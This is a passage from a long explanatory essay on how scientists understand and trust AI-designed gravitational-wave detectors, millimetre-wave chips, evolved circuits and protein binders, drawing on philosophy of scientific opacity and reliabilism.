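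Next, the physicists worked out what each remaining part was for. One group of parts turns the gravitational wave into a change in the light. Others filter that light on its way to the detector, and some contain mirrors of only ten grams, which the light can move. To find out what the ten-gram mirrors contributed to the supernova design, the physicists gave every mirror in the simulation infinite mass, so that light could not push it. The signal was about a thousand times stronger with movable mirrors than with fixed ones, while the noise was only slightly higher. Nobody could give a mirror infinite mass in a laboratory, but doing so in a simulation directly tests how the mirrors' movement affects the signal and noise.

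The physicists also compared designs and found that most of those they investigated turned the gravitational wave into a light signal in the same unusual way. LIGO feeds both arms from one laser through the beamsplitter at the corner. These designs also have a beamsplitter at the corner of an L, but two lasers feed the arms through the arms' most reflective mirrors. Light from both arms meets at the beamsplitter and leaves by two outputs. If the lasers are exactly out of step, the laser light has opposite signs at the two outputs, whereas the signal has the same sign at both. A mirror that closes off one output therefore makes the laser light cancel and the signal add up at the other.

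This side-pumped layout responds to gravitational waves just as LIGO does, but has one fewer thing to control. It also needs less powerful lasers. The all-purpose design uses two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager uses one 152-watt laser.

A physicist who has followed this can predict without a simulation that if the two lasers drift relative to each other, their light will stop cancelling and spill into the output. De Regt's criterion requires this kind of ability. The authors warn that current technology may not keep two separate lasers in step well enough, and suggest splitting the beam of a single laser near the corner instead. That change brings the layout close to the zero-area Sagnac interferometer, a type physicists already knew.

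They explained three designs at this level of detail.

| Design | What the authors found in it | Connection to earlier physics |
|---|---|---|
| All-purpose, 20–5,000 Hz | A three-kilometre cavity filters the signal, and a little of the light returns to the interferometer | Variational readout, an existing proposal for reducing quantum noise |
| Supernovae, 200–1,000 Hz | A ring of mirrors encloses a 17-metre cavity with ten-gram mirrors | A new generalization of the optical spring, in which light pressure acts like a spring on a mirror |
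| Merged neutron stars, 800–3,000 Hz | One laser enters through a recycling mirror at the end, and a short cavity strengthens the signal | The authors call it the least intuitive of the three |

The explanation applies to the simplified detector, which is not always the design that achieved the score. For the neutron-star design, the physicists accepted half the original's sensitivity in exchange for a simpler layout. This reduces the observable volume by about seven-eighths, and whatever produced the lost sensitivity is in the parts they removed.

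Physicists have not explained most of the designs in the collection this way. According to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, many of the tricks in the designs are still "completely alien" to the researchers, who published all 50 so that others could study them.

More recent search programs sometimes remove some of a design's unneeded parts themselves. In *ADAPT for Science*, Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026) used language models to choose starting points from 15,409 earlier detector records and to rewrite the optimization procedure as it ran. In one example, three branches of the detector faded to almost nothing, and the loss fell to 0.155, compared with 0.666 for a standard optimizer that kept the original structure. A physicist then has less to explain, but someone still has to work out what the remaining branches do.

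### Designs that took months, and designs made to be read

Adhikari's account, in Quanta Magazine, of a design with an extra ring shows how long it can take to explain such a design. Adhikari led the team that optimized LIGO in the mid-2000s, so few reviewers could have known the subject better. The program's first outputs were a mess, with no symmetry that a person would have chosen. Even after the team had cleaned one up, Adhikari would have told a student who proposed it, "No, no, that's ridiculous."

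The design had an additional three-kilometre ring between the main interferometer and the detector, where light circulated before leaving. The ring was easy to see in the layout, but the team took months to work out what it was for. They concluded that it probably relied on principles for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier and nobody had pursued experimentally. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known of the idea.

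Krenn had earlier had a similar experience with tabletop experiments. Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* describes Melvin, a program that combined crystals, beamsplitters and other standard parts to produce entangled photons, whose measured properties are linked. In 2016 it found an arrangement of two crystals that produced far more complex entanglement than Krenn had believed two crystals could, and he first thought the program had a bug.

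The crystals sat inside an interferometer, where they acted like a larger number of crystals with overlapping photon paths. Two groups had used overlapping paths in much simpler experiments in the early 1990s. Once Krenn's group saw the connection, they could generalize the method immediately, and a team led by Lan-Tian Feng later built a four-crystal version on a chip. So the explanation extended to new cases, which is a test Hills sets for understanding. But Melvin's designs typically took days or weeks to interpret.

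Krenn's group designed Theseus, the successor to its earlier program, to produce results that people could understand. Theseus represents an experiment as a graph, in which points stand for photon paths and lines for crystals. It deletes lines until every remaining line is necessary for the result. Krenn and colleagues understood these graphs almost immediately.

That is harder to achieve for a gravitational-wave detector, where the exact lengths, masses and laser powers matter as well as the connections. Even a minimal design can baffle people. When PyTheus, a related program, found a simpler way to entangle photons that had never interacted, Krenn was again convinced it was wrong. The group checked it with a separate mathematical analysis, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that they had built the experiment and that it worked.

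A later method aims to find the rule behind a family of designs instead of producing a single design. Gragera Garcés (2026), in *Meta-design*, reports that Sören Arlt and colleagues trained a language model to write Python code that constructs an experiment for any member of a class of quantum states. A physicist can read the code and look for the pattern in it.

The researchers tried 20 classes and got valid code for six. Four of the rules were already known and two were new. The model does not check its own output, so the researchers simulated the states the code would produce and compared them with the targets. They can simulate only a limited number of sizes, though, and the code might fail at the next one. A reader who understands why the rule works has a reason to expect it to hold at larger sizes.

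### When an AI system has advanced understanding

*On Scientific Understanding with Artificial Intelligence* (Krenn et al., 2022) distinguishes three roles an AI system can play. As a *computational microscope*, it supplies information that experiments can't yet provide. As a *resource of inspiration*, it produces surprising results or ideas, from which people then develop an explanation. As an *agent of understanding*, it would reach the general insight itself and apply it elsewhere.

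Urania mostly fits the description of a resource of inspiration, because it produced layouts and scores, and people explained why the side-pumped L works. The simulation with infinitely heavy mirrors is more like the microscope. The code-writing model is harder to place because it produces something general. But Arlt's group recognised and checked the new rules, and the reported work did not require the model to explain any of them.

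Krenn and co-authors base their account of an agent of understanding on de Regt's criterion, and add that the agent should be able to pass its understanding on to a human expert. They propose a test in which a human or machine teacher explains a theory to a student, and a referee then questions the two separately. If the referee finds no difference in quality between their explanations across a range of contexts, the teacher counts as having understood the theory.

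The test is useful because it measures what the student can do afterwards. But like the what-if test for the bridge joint, it needs someone who can judge the answers, and for months nobody in Adhikari's team could have graded an exam about the extra ring. A student and a teacher who share the same plausible but wrong explanation might also pass. A reviewer also has to ask whether the instrument will work, because the criteria only cover whether people have come to understand more physics.

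### What the physicists could vouch for

Before they could explain the design, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari could vouch for its score. In Finesse, the simulator normally used in their field, the design beat an optimized Voyager when the comparison included quantum noise and laser noise. That result has some value because anyone can rerun the calculation. But the narrow resonances had shown that a design can score well by exploiting how the score is calculated, and no one can tell from the score alone whether this has happened again.

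This worry is much smaller for the three designs the authors explained. Other physicists had derived the effects involved, optical springs and variational readout, without Urania, so there is reason to expect the gain to hold outside this particular scoring method. The authors could also say which parts mattered and what might go wrong with them.

The explanation did not cover thermal noise, the random jiggling of the mirror coatings, which the score had also left out. When the physicists calculated this noise for their simplified designs, they found it unacceptably high in those with very short cavities. A longer cavity allows a wider spot of light on the mirror, which reduces the noise, so they raised the minimum length from ten centimetres to five metres and optimized again. Even then, the all-purpose design would need better coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies. An account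 of how the design avoids quantum noise could be entirely correct without mentioning thermal noise, so recognizing the problem took people who knew detectors in general.

A real detector will also differ slightly from its design. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, found that changing a single parameter can shift a detector's predicted properties by up to ten orders of magnitude. They trained a neural network to imitate Finesse, which cut the search from days to hours, and checked the resulting designs in Finesse itself. That check guards against errors in the network but not against anything missing from Finesse. Caltech Experimental Gravity reports that some beamsplitters in Urania's designs would need reflectivities accurate to within about 0.1%, while others could be off by 10%. Operators could correct many errors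 by retuning other parts.

The benefit of a physical test is easier to see in a different detector, which also has an L-shaped cavity but was designed by people. For *DC response of an interferometer topology with an L-shaped cavity* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues built the detector's core on a table, with arms about ten centimetres long. As the theory predicted, the cavity's input mirror behaved as if it were transparent when the laser was in tune with the cavity. The theory also predicted that the light at each output would fall to zero at certain settings, but it did not at two of the three places they measured. Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was the model's assumption of a perfectly shaped and aligned beam. A simulation with a mismatch of about 4% between beam and cavity reproduced the remaining light, and measurements of the actual beam agreed with that figure.

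Nobody has yet built a full-size detector from one of Urania's designs. A successful prototype could justify approving even a design that no one can explain, as engineers do with some evolved circuits, but a full-size prototype is expensive and the collection holds 50 candidates. Given the simulations and the explanation, the authors could reasonably vouch that the side-pumped layout is worth prototyping, but they could not assure an observatory that a four-kilometre version would reach the sensitivity shown on the graph.

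## Radio chips and evolved circuits that work unexplained

A radio chip costs far less to build than a gravitational-wave observatory, so engineers can build a design that nobody can explain and then measure how well it works. Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras have done this with chips for millimetre waves, the band from about 30 to 300 gigahertz that car radars and some 5G links use. They described the method in *Nature Communications* in December 2024.

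At these frequencies, a circuit's performance depends heavily on the shape of the metal on the chip. Metal structures filter signals, split them, and connect one part of the circuit to the next so that power passes through instead of bouncing back. Designers normally start from standard shapes, such as spirals and straight lines, and adjust their sizes. The Princeton group divided the area into a grid of small squares and used a program to choose which to fill with metal. A grid of 25 by 25 squares allows 2⁶²⁵ layouts, or about 10¹⁸⁸.

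### A network that predicts and a search that selects

A simulator can predict how any of these layouts will behave by solving Maxwell's equations, which govern electric and magnetic fields. But a full simulation is too slow to run for every candidate in a long search. The group therefore ran many simulations in advance and used the results to train a convolutional neural network, a type often used on images. Given a picture of a layout, the network predicts its scattering parameters, which describe how much of a wave entering at one port comes back and how much leaves through each of the others.

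*Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, a summary of the research, describes how the search used these predictions. The program generated 4,000 random layouts, and the network predicted the properties of each. The program kept the layouts whose predicted properties were closest to the target, altered them at random to make another 4,000, and repeated the process. Designing a structure 300 micrometres across took about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods.

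A search like this tends to pick layouts that the network overrates, because overestimating a layout's performance makes the search more likely to choose it. The designs therefore need to be tested as finished chips. According to MathWorks' *Can AI create better wireless chip designs than humans?*, a commercial foundry made several of the group's structures and a complete amplifier, and the chips performed much as the network had predicted. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (Karahan, Liu and Sengupta, 2023) reports that an earlier amplifier delivered roughly 47 to 89 milliwatts at every frequency from 30 to 94 gigahertz, with an efficiency of 16 to 25%.

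In *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design* (2025), the group describes a later system that also chooses the circuit around the metal, and reports measurements on finished chips.

### What people do not understand about the layouts

"Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said of the layouts in The Engineer. This is true in the sense that engineers can't say why one arrangement of squares meets the requirement when a similar one does not. They do know what the chip has to do, because they wrote the requirement. They also know the physics, which has been settled since the nineteenth century, and can calculate the fields in any particular layout as finely as they like. But they fail de Regt's test of intelligibility, because they cannot tell roughly what a change would do without calculating it.

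A group at the University of Southern California has the same difficulty without using a neural network. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes how Vinay Chenna's program starts from a simple shape such as a spiral, flips squares at random on up to seven layers of metal, runs a full simulation after each change, and keeps the changes that help. Every step is easy to follow, but neither Chenna nor Chenna's supervisor, Hossein Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, has an explanation for why the final shapes work.

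Engineers have begun to explain, in part, how such designs work. Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization*, used a similar method to design a filter that passes signals up to 7 gigahertz and weakens those above 9.5 gigahertz at least a hundredfold. They built the filter on a circuit board and moved a tiny optical probe across it to map the electric field.

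At the frequencies that the filter passes, the field followed a continuous path of metal from input to output, although some squares touched only at their corners. A gap one square wide separated this path from more metal alongside it. The researchers think coupling across the gap may slow the wave. At 10 gigahertz, the field was concentrated near the input and little power reached the output. The overall pattern looks rather like that of a conventional filter made of coupled lines and stubs, which are short dead-end branches. The map gives a rough idea of how the filter works but doesn't show what each square contributes.

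Some of the squares may contribute nothing. Many layouts might meet the same requirement, and a search stops when it finds one that is good enough, so the design may have this shape partly because the program happened to try it.

The Princeton group's latest attempt at an explanation uses another AI system, the language model Claude Opus 5.5. In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) gave it layouts as plain text, with no calculator or simulator. They asked it to describe each layout as an equivalent circuit, a network of familiar parts that should behave the same way. It correctly traced which pieces of metal connected the ports in all 22 cases. It described one layout as a ladder of standard elements and dismissed several pieces of unconnected metal as irrelevant.

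Its predictions matched the shape of the simulated behaviour fairly well, but for the designs from the search, they typically placed features about 16% too low in frequency. Most of the error came from the circuits it proposed, not from its arithmetic. It also identified the intended frequency of only three of the search's eight designs.

Zhou and Sengupta then gave the model seven designs that had failed their specifications. It could change up to twelve squares and see five simulations. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. In one case it identified a large piece of metal as a plate connected only to ground. It changed two squares to attach the plate to the signal path instead. It predicted that the loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels, and the simulation gave 0.46.

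Hills's account of understanding requires abilities like predicting what an altered layout will do, and a designer can check an equivalent circuit in a way that nobody can check a grid of squares. But the evidence is thin so far. Zhou and Sengupta ran each repair only once, and only in simulation. They also did not compare the model with a simple search allowed the same number of changes, so trial and error might have fixed some of the designs too.

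A reviewer may also be able to ask for a more readable design. According to Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss*, the Princeton group has built a setting that produces layouts closer to traditional ones. These are easier to analyse and debug but may perform less well.

### Thompson's circuit

All of these searches used a simulator, directly or through a network trained on one. They could select a layout only for effects the simulator includes, and those effects should be present in every chip a foundry makes to the same drawing, within its tolerances. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran a search without a simulator, and he described the result in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997).

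Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells and connections a user can rearrange by loading a new configuration. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, using a ten-by-ten block of cells and no clock to keep time. A genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best of the previous ones, loaded each configuration onto the actual chip and scored its output. After a few thousand generations, the circuit could distinguish the tones with far fewer parts than an engineer would expect to need.

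To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values, one after another. For most of the hundred cells, this made no difference. But the circuit worked worse when he fixed a handful of cells that had no wired path to the output. These cells must have affected the others by a route not in the wiring diagram, perhaps through the power supply or stray electromagnetic coupling.

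The circuit's performance also depended on where it was placed. When Thompson loaded it onto a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and it needed further evolution to recover. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* reports that the circuit did not work reliably on other chips of the same type.

Sengupta's remark would fit this circuit much better than it fits the Princeton chips. An engineer who can't explain a Princeton layout can still list what its behaviour depends on: the shape of the metal, and the electrical properties of the metal and the materials around it. Nobody had such a list for Thompson's circuit, and a reviewer who had tested it on Thompson's bench would have had no reason to suspect that the next chip off the production line would behave differently.

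### The case for relying on a record

Some philosophers think a good record can be enough. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend *computational reliabilism*, a position they developed for computer simulations. On this view, a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it produces correct results most of the time, even if the person cannot follow how it got there.

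Schmidt and Blatt start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's account of *opacity*. In the definition they quote, a process is opaque to someone who does not know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. A large simulation involves billions of steps, so no human could check them all. If people had to follow a computation before relying on it, they would have to give up ordinary engineering software along with AI-designed chips. The highway engineer who reruns the load cases on independent software cannot follow every step of that software either.

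Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for reliability. Applied to an unexplained amplifier, they might look like this:

- Verification and validation: engineers check that the simulator solves its equations correctly and that its answers match measurements.
- Robustness analysis: they vary the layout or the model slightly and see whether the result survives.
- A history of successes and failures: they look at how earlier chips from the same method turned out.
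- Expert knowledge: people who know radio chips judge whether the model and its results make sense.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the position to algorithms in general and contrasts it with the view that people must justify an algorithm's output by showing how its internal mechanisms produced it. Durán calls the position *externalist*, meaning that facts can justify a belief even if the believer cannot inspect them.

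One difficulty is deciding which track record counts. A new layout has none of its own. The simulator has a long one, but mostly with conventional shapes rather than squares that touch only at their corners. The search method has a short one, and the published chips are probably the ones that worked. A reviewer can get quite different estimates of reliability depending on which record they use, and choosing well requires some idea of what the new layout has in common with the old ones.

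Humphreys also raises the problem of errors that are statistically insignificant but serious. Even if an algorithm is right 9,999 times in 10,000, Humphreys thinks people should stop regarding the algorithm as reliable if its one error is wild enough. Durán answers with further conditions meant to prevent such errors. The reply is reasonable, but it implies that a high success rate is not sufficient by itself.

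Believing that a design works is also different from vouching for it. An engineer might be justified in believing that an amplifier works without being able to say why, but customers who rely on the engineer's word can reasonably ask for grounds. A reliabilist can point to the four kinds of evidence, all of which an engineer can show to a customer. But the last of them is expertise, and deciding which variations to try in a robustness analysis also takes expertise. So computational reliabilism still requires people who understand the field, even though it doesn't require an explanation of the particular design.

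### What 3,000 clean tests support

Suppose a company wants to put an unexplained amplifier into car radars, and its engineers test it 3,000 times without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the tests leave plausible, the engineers set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

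*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. If the rate were higher, they would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. They would need about three million tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in a million.

The tests must be independent, and those the search used to choose the design don't count, because the design was selected for passing them. The number of chips tested also matters. If some chips are faulty from the start and any test of a faulty chip would reveal the fault, the same 3,000 tests support very different conclusions about the next chip from the factory, depending on how many chips they covered.

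| How the engineers spread 3,000 clean tests | Highest plausible share of faulty chips |
|---|---|
| 3,000 tests of one chip | 95% |
| 300 tests on each of ten chips | 26% |
| One test on each of 3,000 chips | 0.1% |

Thompson's circuit belongs in the top row. The genetic algorithm had measured the circuit's ancestors many times, but always on the same piece of silicon.

Even the bottom row holds only for conditions like those in the tests. Suppose the engineers tested every amplifier at room temperature, but cars spend 1% of their driving time in heat that makes the amplifiers fail half the time. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%, five times the limit the tests seemed to establish. Another 3,000 tests at room temperature would not reveal the problem.

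If the engineers had instead drawn their conditions at random from real driving, about 30 of the 3,000 tests would have been hot and about 15 would have failed. The chance of seeing no failures would have been roughly three in ten million. But someone first has to decide what counts as a condition. Temperature is an obvious candidate, and chip designers routinely check it along with supply voltage and manufacturing variations. Even so, *End-to-End AI and Transfer Learning-Based Power Amplifier Synthesis* (2026), a paper on designing for these variations, notes that most recent AI methods either target a single design point or rely on computation-heavy simulations of many.

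### Knowing which conditions to test

The electric-field map of the microwave filter shows how an explanation could help an engineer choose what to test. If Zhou and colleagues are right that coupling across the narrow gap slows the wave, anything that changes the gap's electrical properties could shift the frequencies that the filter passes. Water has a far higher permittivity than air and would strengthen the coupling, so an engineer who knew about the gap would want to test the filter with condensation on it. A protective coating would be worth testing for the same reason. The engineer could probably spend less time on supply voltage, since the filter is just patterned metal and has no power supply.

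Simulation can do part of this work without an explanation. On a grid of 25 by 25 squares, a program can flip each of the 625 squares in turn and report which changes spoil the performance. Testing every pair of squares, about 195,000 in all, is still manageable with a fast network. An engineer could learn this way that one corner of the layout is delicate and ask the foundry to take particular care with it, without knowing why it is delicate.

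However, the program varies only what someone has set it to vary. If a customer later fits a metal lid close above the filter to keep out interference, neither the 195,000 simulations nor the test record will include it, because the lid is not part of the layout. An engineer who knows that the filter relies on fields spreading into the space around its metal has a reason to measure the filter again with the lid on.

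## Proteins designed by one opaque model and screened by another

Engineers who doubt a neural network's prediction about a microwave filter can check it against Maxwell's equations. Protein designers have no reference as trustworthy and practical. Physicists know the forces that fold a protein, but simulating them accurately for thousands of candidates would take far too much computing, so designers usually check one neural network's output with another.

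A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. A *binder* is a protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as a receptor on a cancer cell. Biochemists use binders in drugs, diagnostic tests and research. A chain of 80 amino acids can have about 10¹⁰⁴ possible sequences. Designers used to fit small standard shapes against the target and choose the amino acids with approximate energy formulas. According to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*, fewer than 1% of these designs generally worked, and for some targets fewer than 0.01% did. In 2023, *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* reported that screening designs with a structure-prediction network before making them raised the success rate nearly tenfold.

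### Designing with AlphaFold

The best known of these networks is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. BindCraft, published in *Nature* in 2025, uses AlphaFold both to design binders and to check them. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describes the steps. BindCraft starts with a random sequence. A version of AlphaFold2 trained on groups of proteins that stick together predicts how the sequence would sit against the target and gives a confidence score. BindCraft calculates which changes to the sequence would raise the score, makes them, and repeats the process.

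A second network then rewrites the parts that do not touch the target, so that the protein is easier to produce and dissolve. Finally, a version of AlphaFold2 trained only on single proteins predicts the arrangement again. BindCraft discards designs that score low or end up too far from their original position. The review *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* gives the developers' laboratory success rates as 10 to 100%, depending on the target.

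A newer system also automates the choices a human designer would make when using such programs. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), the AI company Anthropic gave two of its language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, a 16,000-word protocol and a computing budget. People chose 16 targets and ordered the finished proteins. The language models decided which part of each target to bind, installed open-source design programs, scored the candidates with three structure predictors, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target in each campaign.

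Two contract laboratories made and tested the designs without seeing each other's data. One target clumped together during the tests and gave no usable results. Of the 1,320 designs tested against the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound. The rate varied widely between targets, as these eleven show.

| Target | What it is | Designs that bound | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | Receptor on immune cells | 72 of 90 | 80% |
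| VEGF-A | Growth factor for blood vessels | 54 of 90 | 60% |
| IL-7Rα | Receptor for an immune signal | 49 of 90 | 54% |
| RBX1 | Part of an enzyme that marks proteins for disposal | 28 of 90 | 31% |
| Latent GDF-8 | Inactive form of a protein that limits muscle growth | 14 of 60 | 23% |
| Nipah G | Surface protein of the Nipah virus | 19 of 90 | 21% |
| EGFR | Receptor for a growth factor | 10 of 90 | 11% |
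| TNFα | Inflammation signal | 12 of 150 | 8% |
| BBF-14 | Artificial protein that does not exist in nature | 3 of 90 | 3% |
| 15-PGDH | Human enzyme | 1 of 30 | 3% |
| MBP | Bacterial protein that binds the sugar maltose | 0 of 90 | 0% |

These are good results by the standards of the field. In an open competition to design binders for RBX1, only 9 of 245 comparable entries bound. The scores were also useful for choosing between designs for the same target, and 49% of the designs that the language models ranked first bound. But the scores were almost no help in predicting the failures. The median score was between 0.68 and 0.70 for the three targets at the bottom of the table, and 0.72 for VEGF-A and Nipah G.

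Readers have to check whether a "success rate" refers to computational predictions or to binding in a laboratory. *AlphaDesign*, which describes another design method based on AlphaFold, reports that 39.1% of its 50-amino-acid binders were successful by standard computational measures. The rate falls to 6% under a stricter threshold. Both figures come from AlphaFold's own predictions, not from laboratory tests.

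### What a reviewer can see of the pipeline

Opacity, in Humphreys's sense, depends on both the process and what a person knows. A biochemist who cannot read computer code could learn to, but no one could learn to follow all the steps by which AlphaFold2 uses its roughly 90 million learned numbers to turn a sequence into a shape.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2022), Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency: knowing the algorithm a system follows, knowing how programmers wrote that algorithm in code, and knowing what happened when the code ran on particular hardware and data. Creel recommends looking for whichever kind is most useful for the task.

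The protein pipeline is least transparent in its algorithm. The developers of the structure predictors have described how they built and trained these networks, but nobody can state the rule by which one scores one sequence 0.7 and another 0.4. The code is much easier to inspect, because every design and scoring program in the Anthropic campaigns is open-source. The language models that chose among those programs are not open-source, but Anthropic published the prompts it gave them.

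The record of the run mattered because the language models had used different predictors and settings in different campaigns. Shanehsazzadeh had to score every design again under uniform settings before comparing them. The record can also explain a strange result. Designs for the gene-editing protein SpCas9 scored close to zero, yet one of them bound it tightly. Most of the predictions had got the shape of the target itself wrong, which a reviewer could discover without knowing anything about the 90 million numbers.

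### Sullivan's argument about missing evidence

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that opacity does not in itself stop people from using a model to understand the world. The argument begins with a transparent model. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board ended up segregated, even though a coin could be in the minority in its neighbourhood without being moved.

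Schelling's model shows how mild preferences could segregate a city, but not whether they have segregated any actual city, since institutional racism might be responsible instead. Sullivan calls this gap *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to the thing people want to understand. Studies in the early 1990s provided limited evidence that such preferences do contribute to segregation. This evidence allowed the model to explain something about real cities, although it revealed nothing new about the model itself.

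A climate scientist whose model uses factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, does not need to know which of two standard methods the program uses to calculate them. Sullivan accepts, however, that some knowledge of the model is necessary. If people knew only that mixed boards went into Schelling's model and segregated boards came out, they could not explain anything with it. Neural networks are less opaque than that, because their developers know how they trained and tested them and can find out roughly which features matter, for example by mapping which parts of a photograph most affect the answer.

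Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

- A skin-lesion classifier tells melanoma from harmless moles in photographs, and its developers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer, so the network can help them explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Its developers trained it mainly on white skin, and it is unreliable on other skin.
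- Deep Patient, which its developers trained on the records of about 700,000 hospital patients, predicts 78 medical conditions, including schizophrenia. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, probably because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test says little about a patient. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. It shows that records can predict disease and gives researchers hypotheses to test, but does not explain why a patient becomes ill.
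- A third network guessed which of two people on a dating website was gay, and was right for 91% of pairs of men and 83% of pairs of women when it had five photographs of each person. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both faces and sexual orientation. But many of the features it used were matters of grooming and of how people pose for dating profiles, and other evidence counts against the theory. Sullivan concludes that the network gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

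The three networks are equally opaque but differ greatly in what people can understand with them, so Sullivan attributes the difference to the evidence for the link.

### Objections to the argument

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart agree that evidence for the link matters, but they deny that opacity is harmless. They argue that comparing equally opaque networks cannot show what would happen if one were less opaque. They also reject the analogy with factorials. People who use a factorial know the rule, however the program calculates it, but nobody can write down the rule for recognising a handwritten digit. Nobody can list the right answers either, because even at 28 by 28 pixels there are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images. And if people don't know which features a network relies on, it may be succeeding for the wrong reasons and so fail to explain anything. They accept that such a network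 can still give some objectual understanding, for example by revealing correlations across a field.

Sullivan, in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, accepts something close to their main point. Before researchers can compare a pattern in the network with the world, they have to extract it, and the extracted version has to match what the network does. Sullivan calls this the internal problem of opacity and treats the shortage of outside evidence as the external problem. On this view, the more harm a mistake could do, the more transparency and outside evidence people should require. The dating-site network would need unusually strong evidence because people have used theories linking faces to character to justify racism and eugenics.

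Other critics think the idea of a link is too simple. Michael Tamir and Elay Shech distinguish whether a model represents the right thing from whether evidence supports its connection to that thing. Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, largely welcomes the distinction and illustrates it with a network for predicting deaths from pneumonia, which classed patients with asthma as low risk. The pattern was real, but only because hospitals already had treatment plans for these patients. A doctor who used the prediction to decide who needed treatment could have made a fatal mistake.

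Tamir and Shech also propose that people use such models to understand the relationships between features in the data. They think expecting a model to explain why a feature is predictive is inappropriate. Sullivan replies that scientists use these relationships as a means to something else. A model can lead researchers to an explanation that they then support with other evidence, even if the model does not contain that explanation.

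Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks this still expects too much of the models. In Jensen's view, people usually don't know the causal mechanism behind the patterns a network finds. Jensen would treat the networks as phenomenological models, which describe what happens without giving the mechanism. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, gives a reason to expect this problem. In the kind of data where machine learning does best, many incompatible mechanisms would produce nearly the same observations, so accurate predictions and a coherent story are not enough to show that a model has found the right one.

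Jensen's description fits the protein results fairly well. There is now plenty of evidence about how often high-scoring designs bind, but nobody has determined the structure of any of the Anthropic designs, so every picture of one attached to its target is a prediction. Shanehsazzadeh reports a result that bears on whether people can reason from these pictures. In the pictures, some binders touch only amino acids that are the same in the human and mouse versions of the target. A biochemist would expect nearly all of these binders to bind the mouse protein too, but only 36% did, compared with 52% of those where the area they touch has five or more differences between the two versions.

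That comparison does not prove that the pictures are wrong, because it mixes several targets and a difference elsewhere in a protein can change its shape. But the what-if question was natural, and the obvious way to answer it from the pictures failed.

### Suggesting a design and testing it

A company that needs only a protein that binds may not care about the mechanism. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, uses a similar point to explain why scientists are more optimistic about AI than philosophers. Philosophers distinguish the *context of discovery*, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the *context of justification*, in which people test whether it is right. Duede argues that when an opaque network contributes to discovery and scientists justify the result by other means, the opacity need not make the result less secure. For example, a sensor that measures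 binding works the same way whether a sequence came from a neural network, a biochemist or a random-number generator.

The same network can be used in either way, though. If a doctor takes a biopsy of every mole that the skin-lesion classifier marks as suspicious, the biopsy provides the justification. If the doctor also sends patients home because the classifier marked their moles as harmless, nobody tests those moles, and the classifier's answer is the only justification. Similarly, nobody made the protein candidates that scored too low, so the laboratory results don't show how many good binders the predictors rejected. A drug company loses some opportunities this way, which is less serious than missing a melanoma that could kill a patient.

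People who work with these tools may also get better at making proteins do what they want. Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* counts this as a distinct kind of understanding. On this account, people have *pragmatic understanding* of a system if they have the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully for their own ends, and deserve credit for acquiring those skills. Someone who has learned to find tumours in X-rays can have it without being able to state a method.

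Stuart thinks a laboratory that uses AlphaFold has some pragmatic understanding of protein folding, distributed among its scientists and instruments. In Stuart's view, AlphaFold has none by itself because it is not responsible for its abilities. The laboratory's skills do not explain why a protein folds as it does, but Stuart thinks people often need such skills before they can grasp an explanation.

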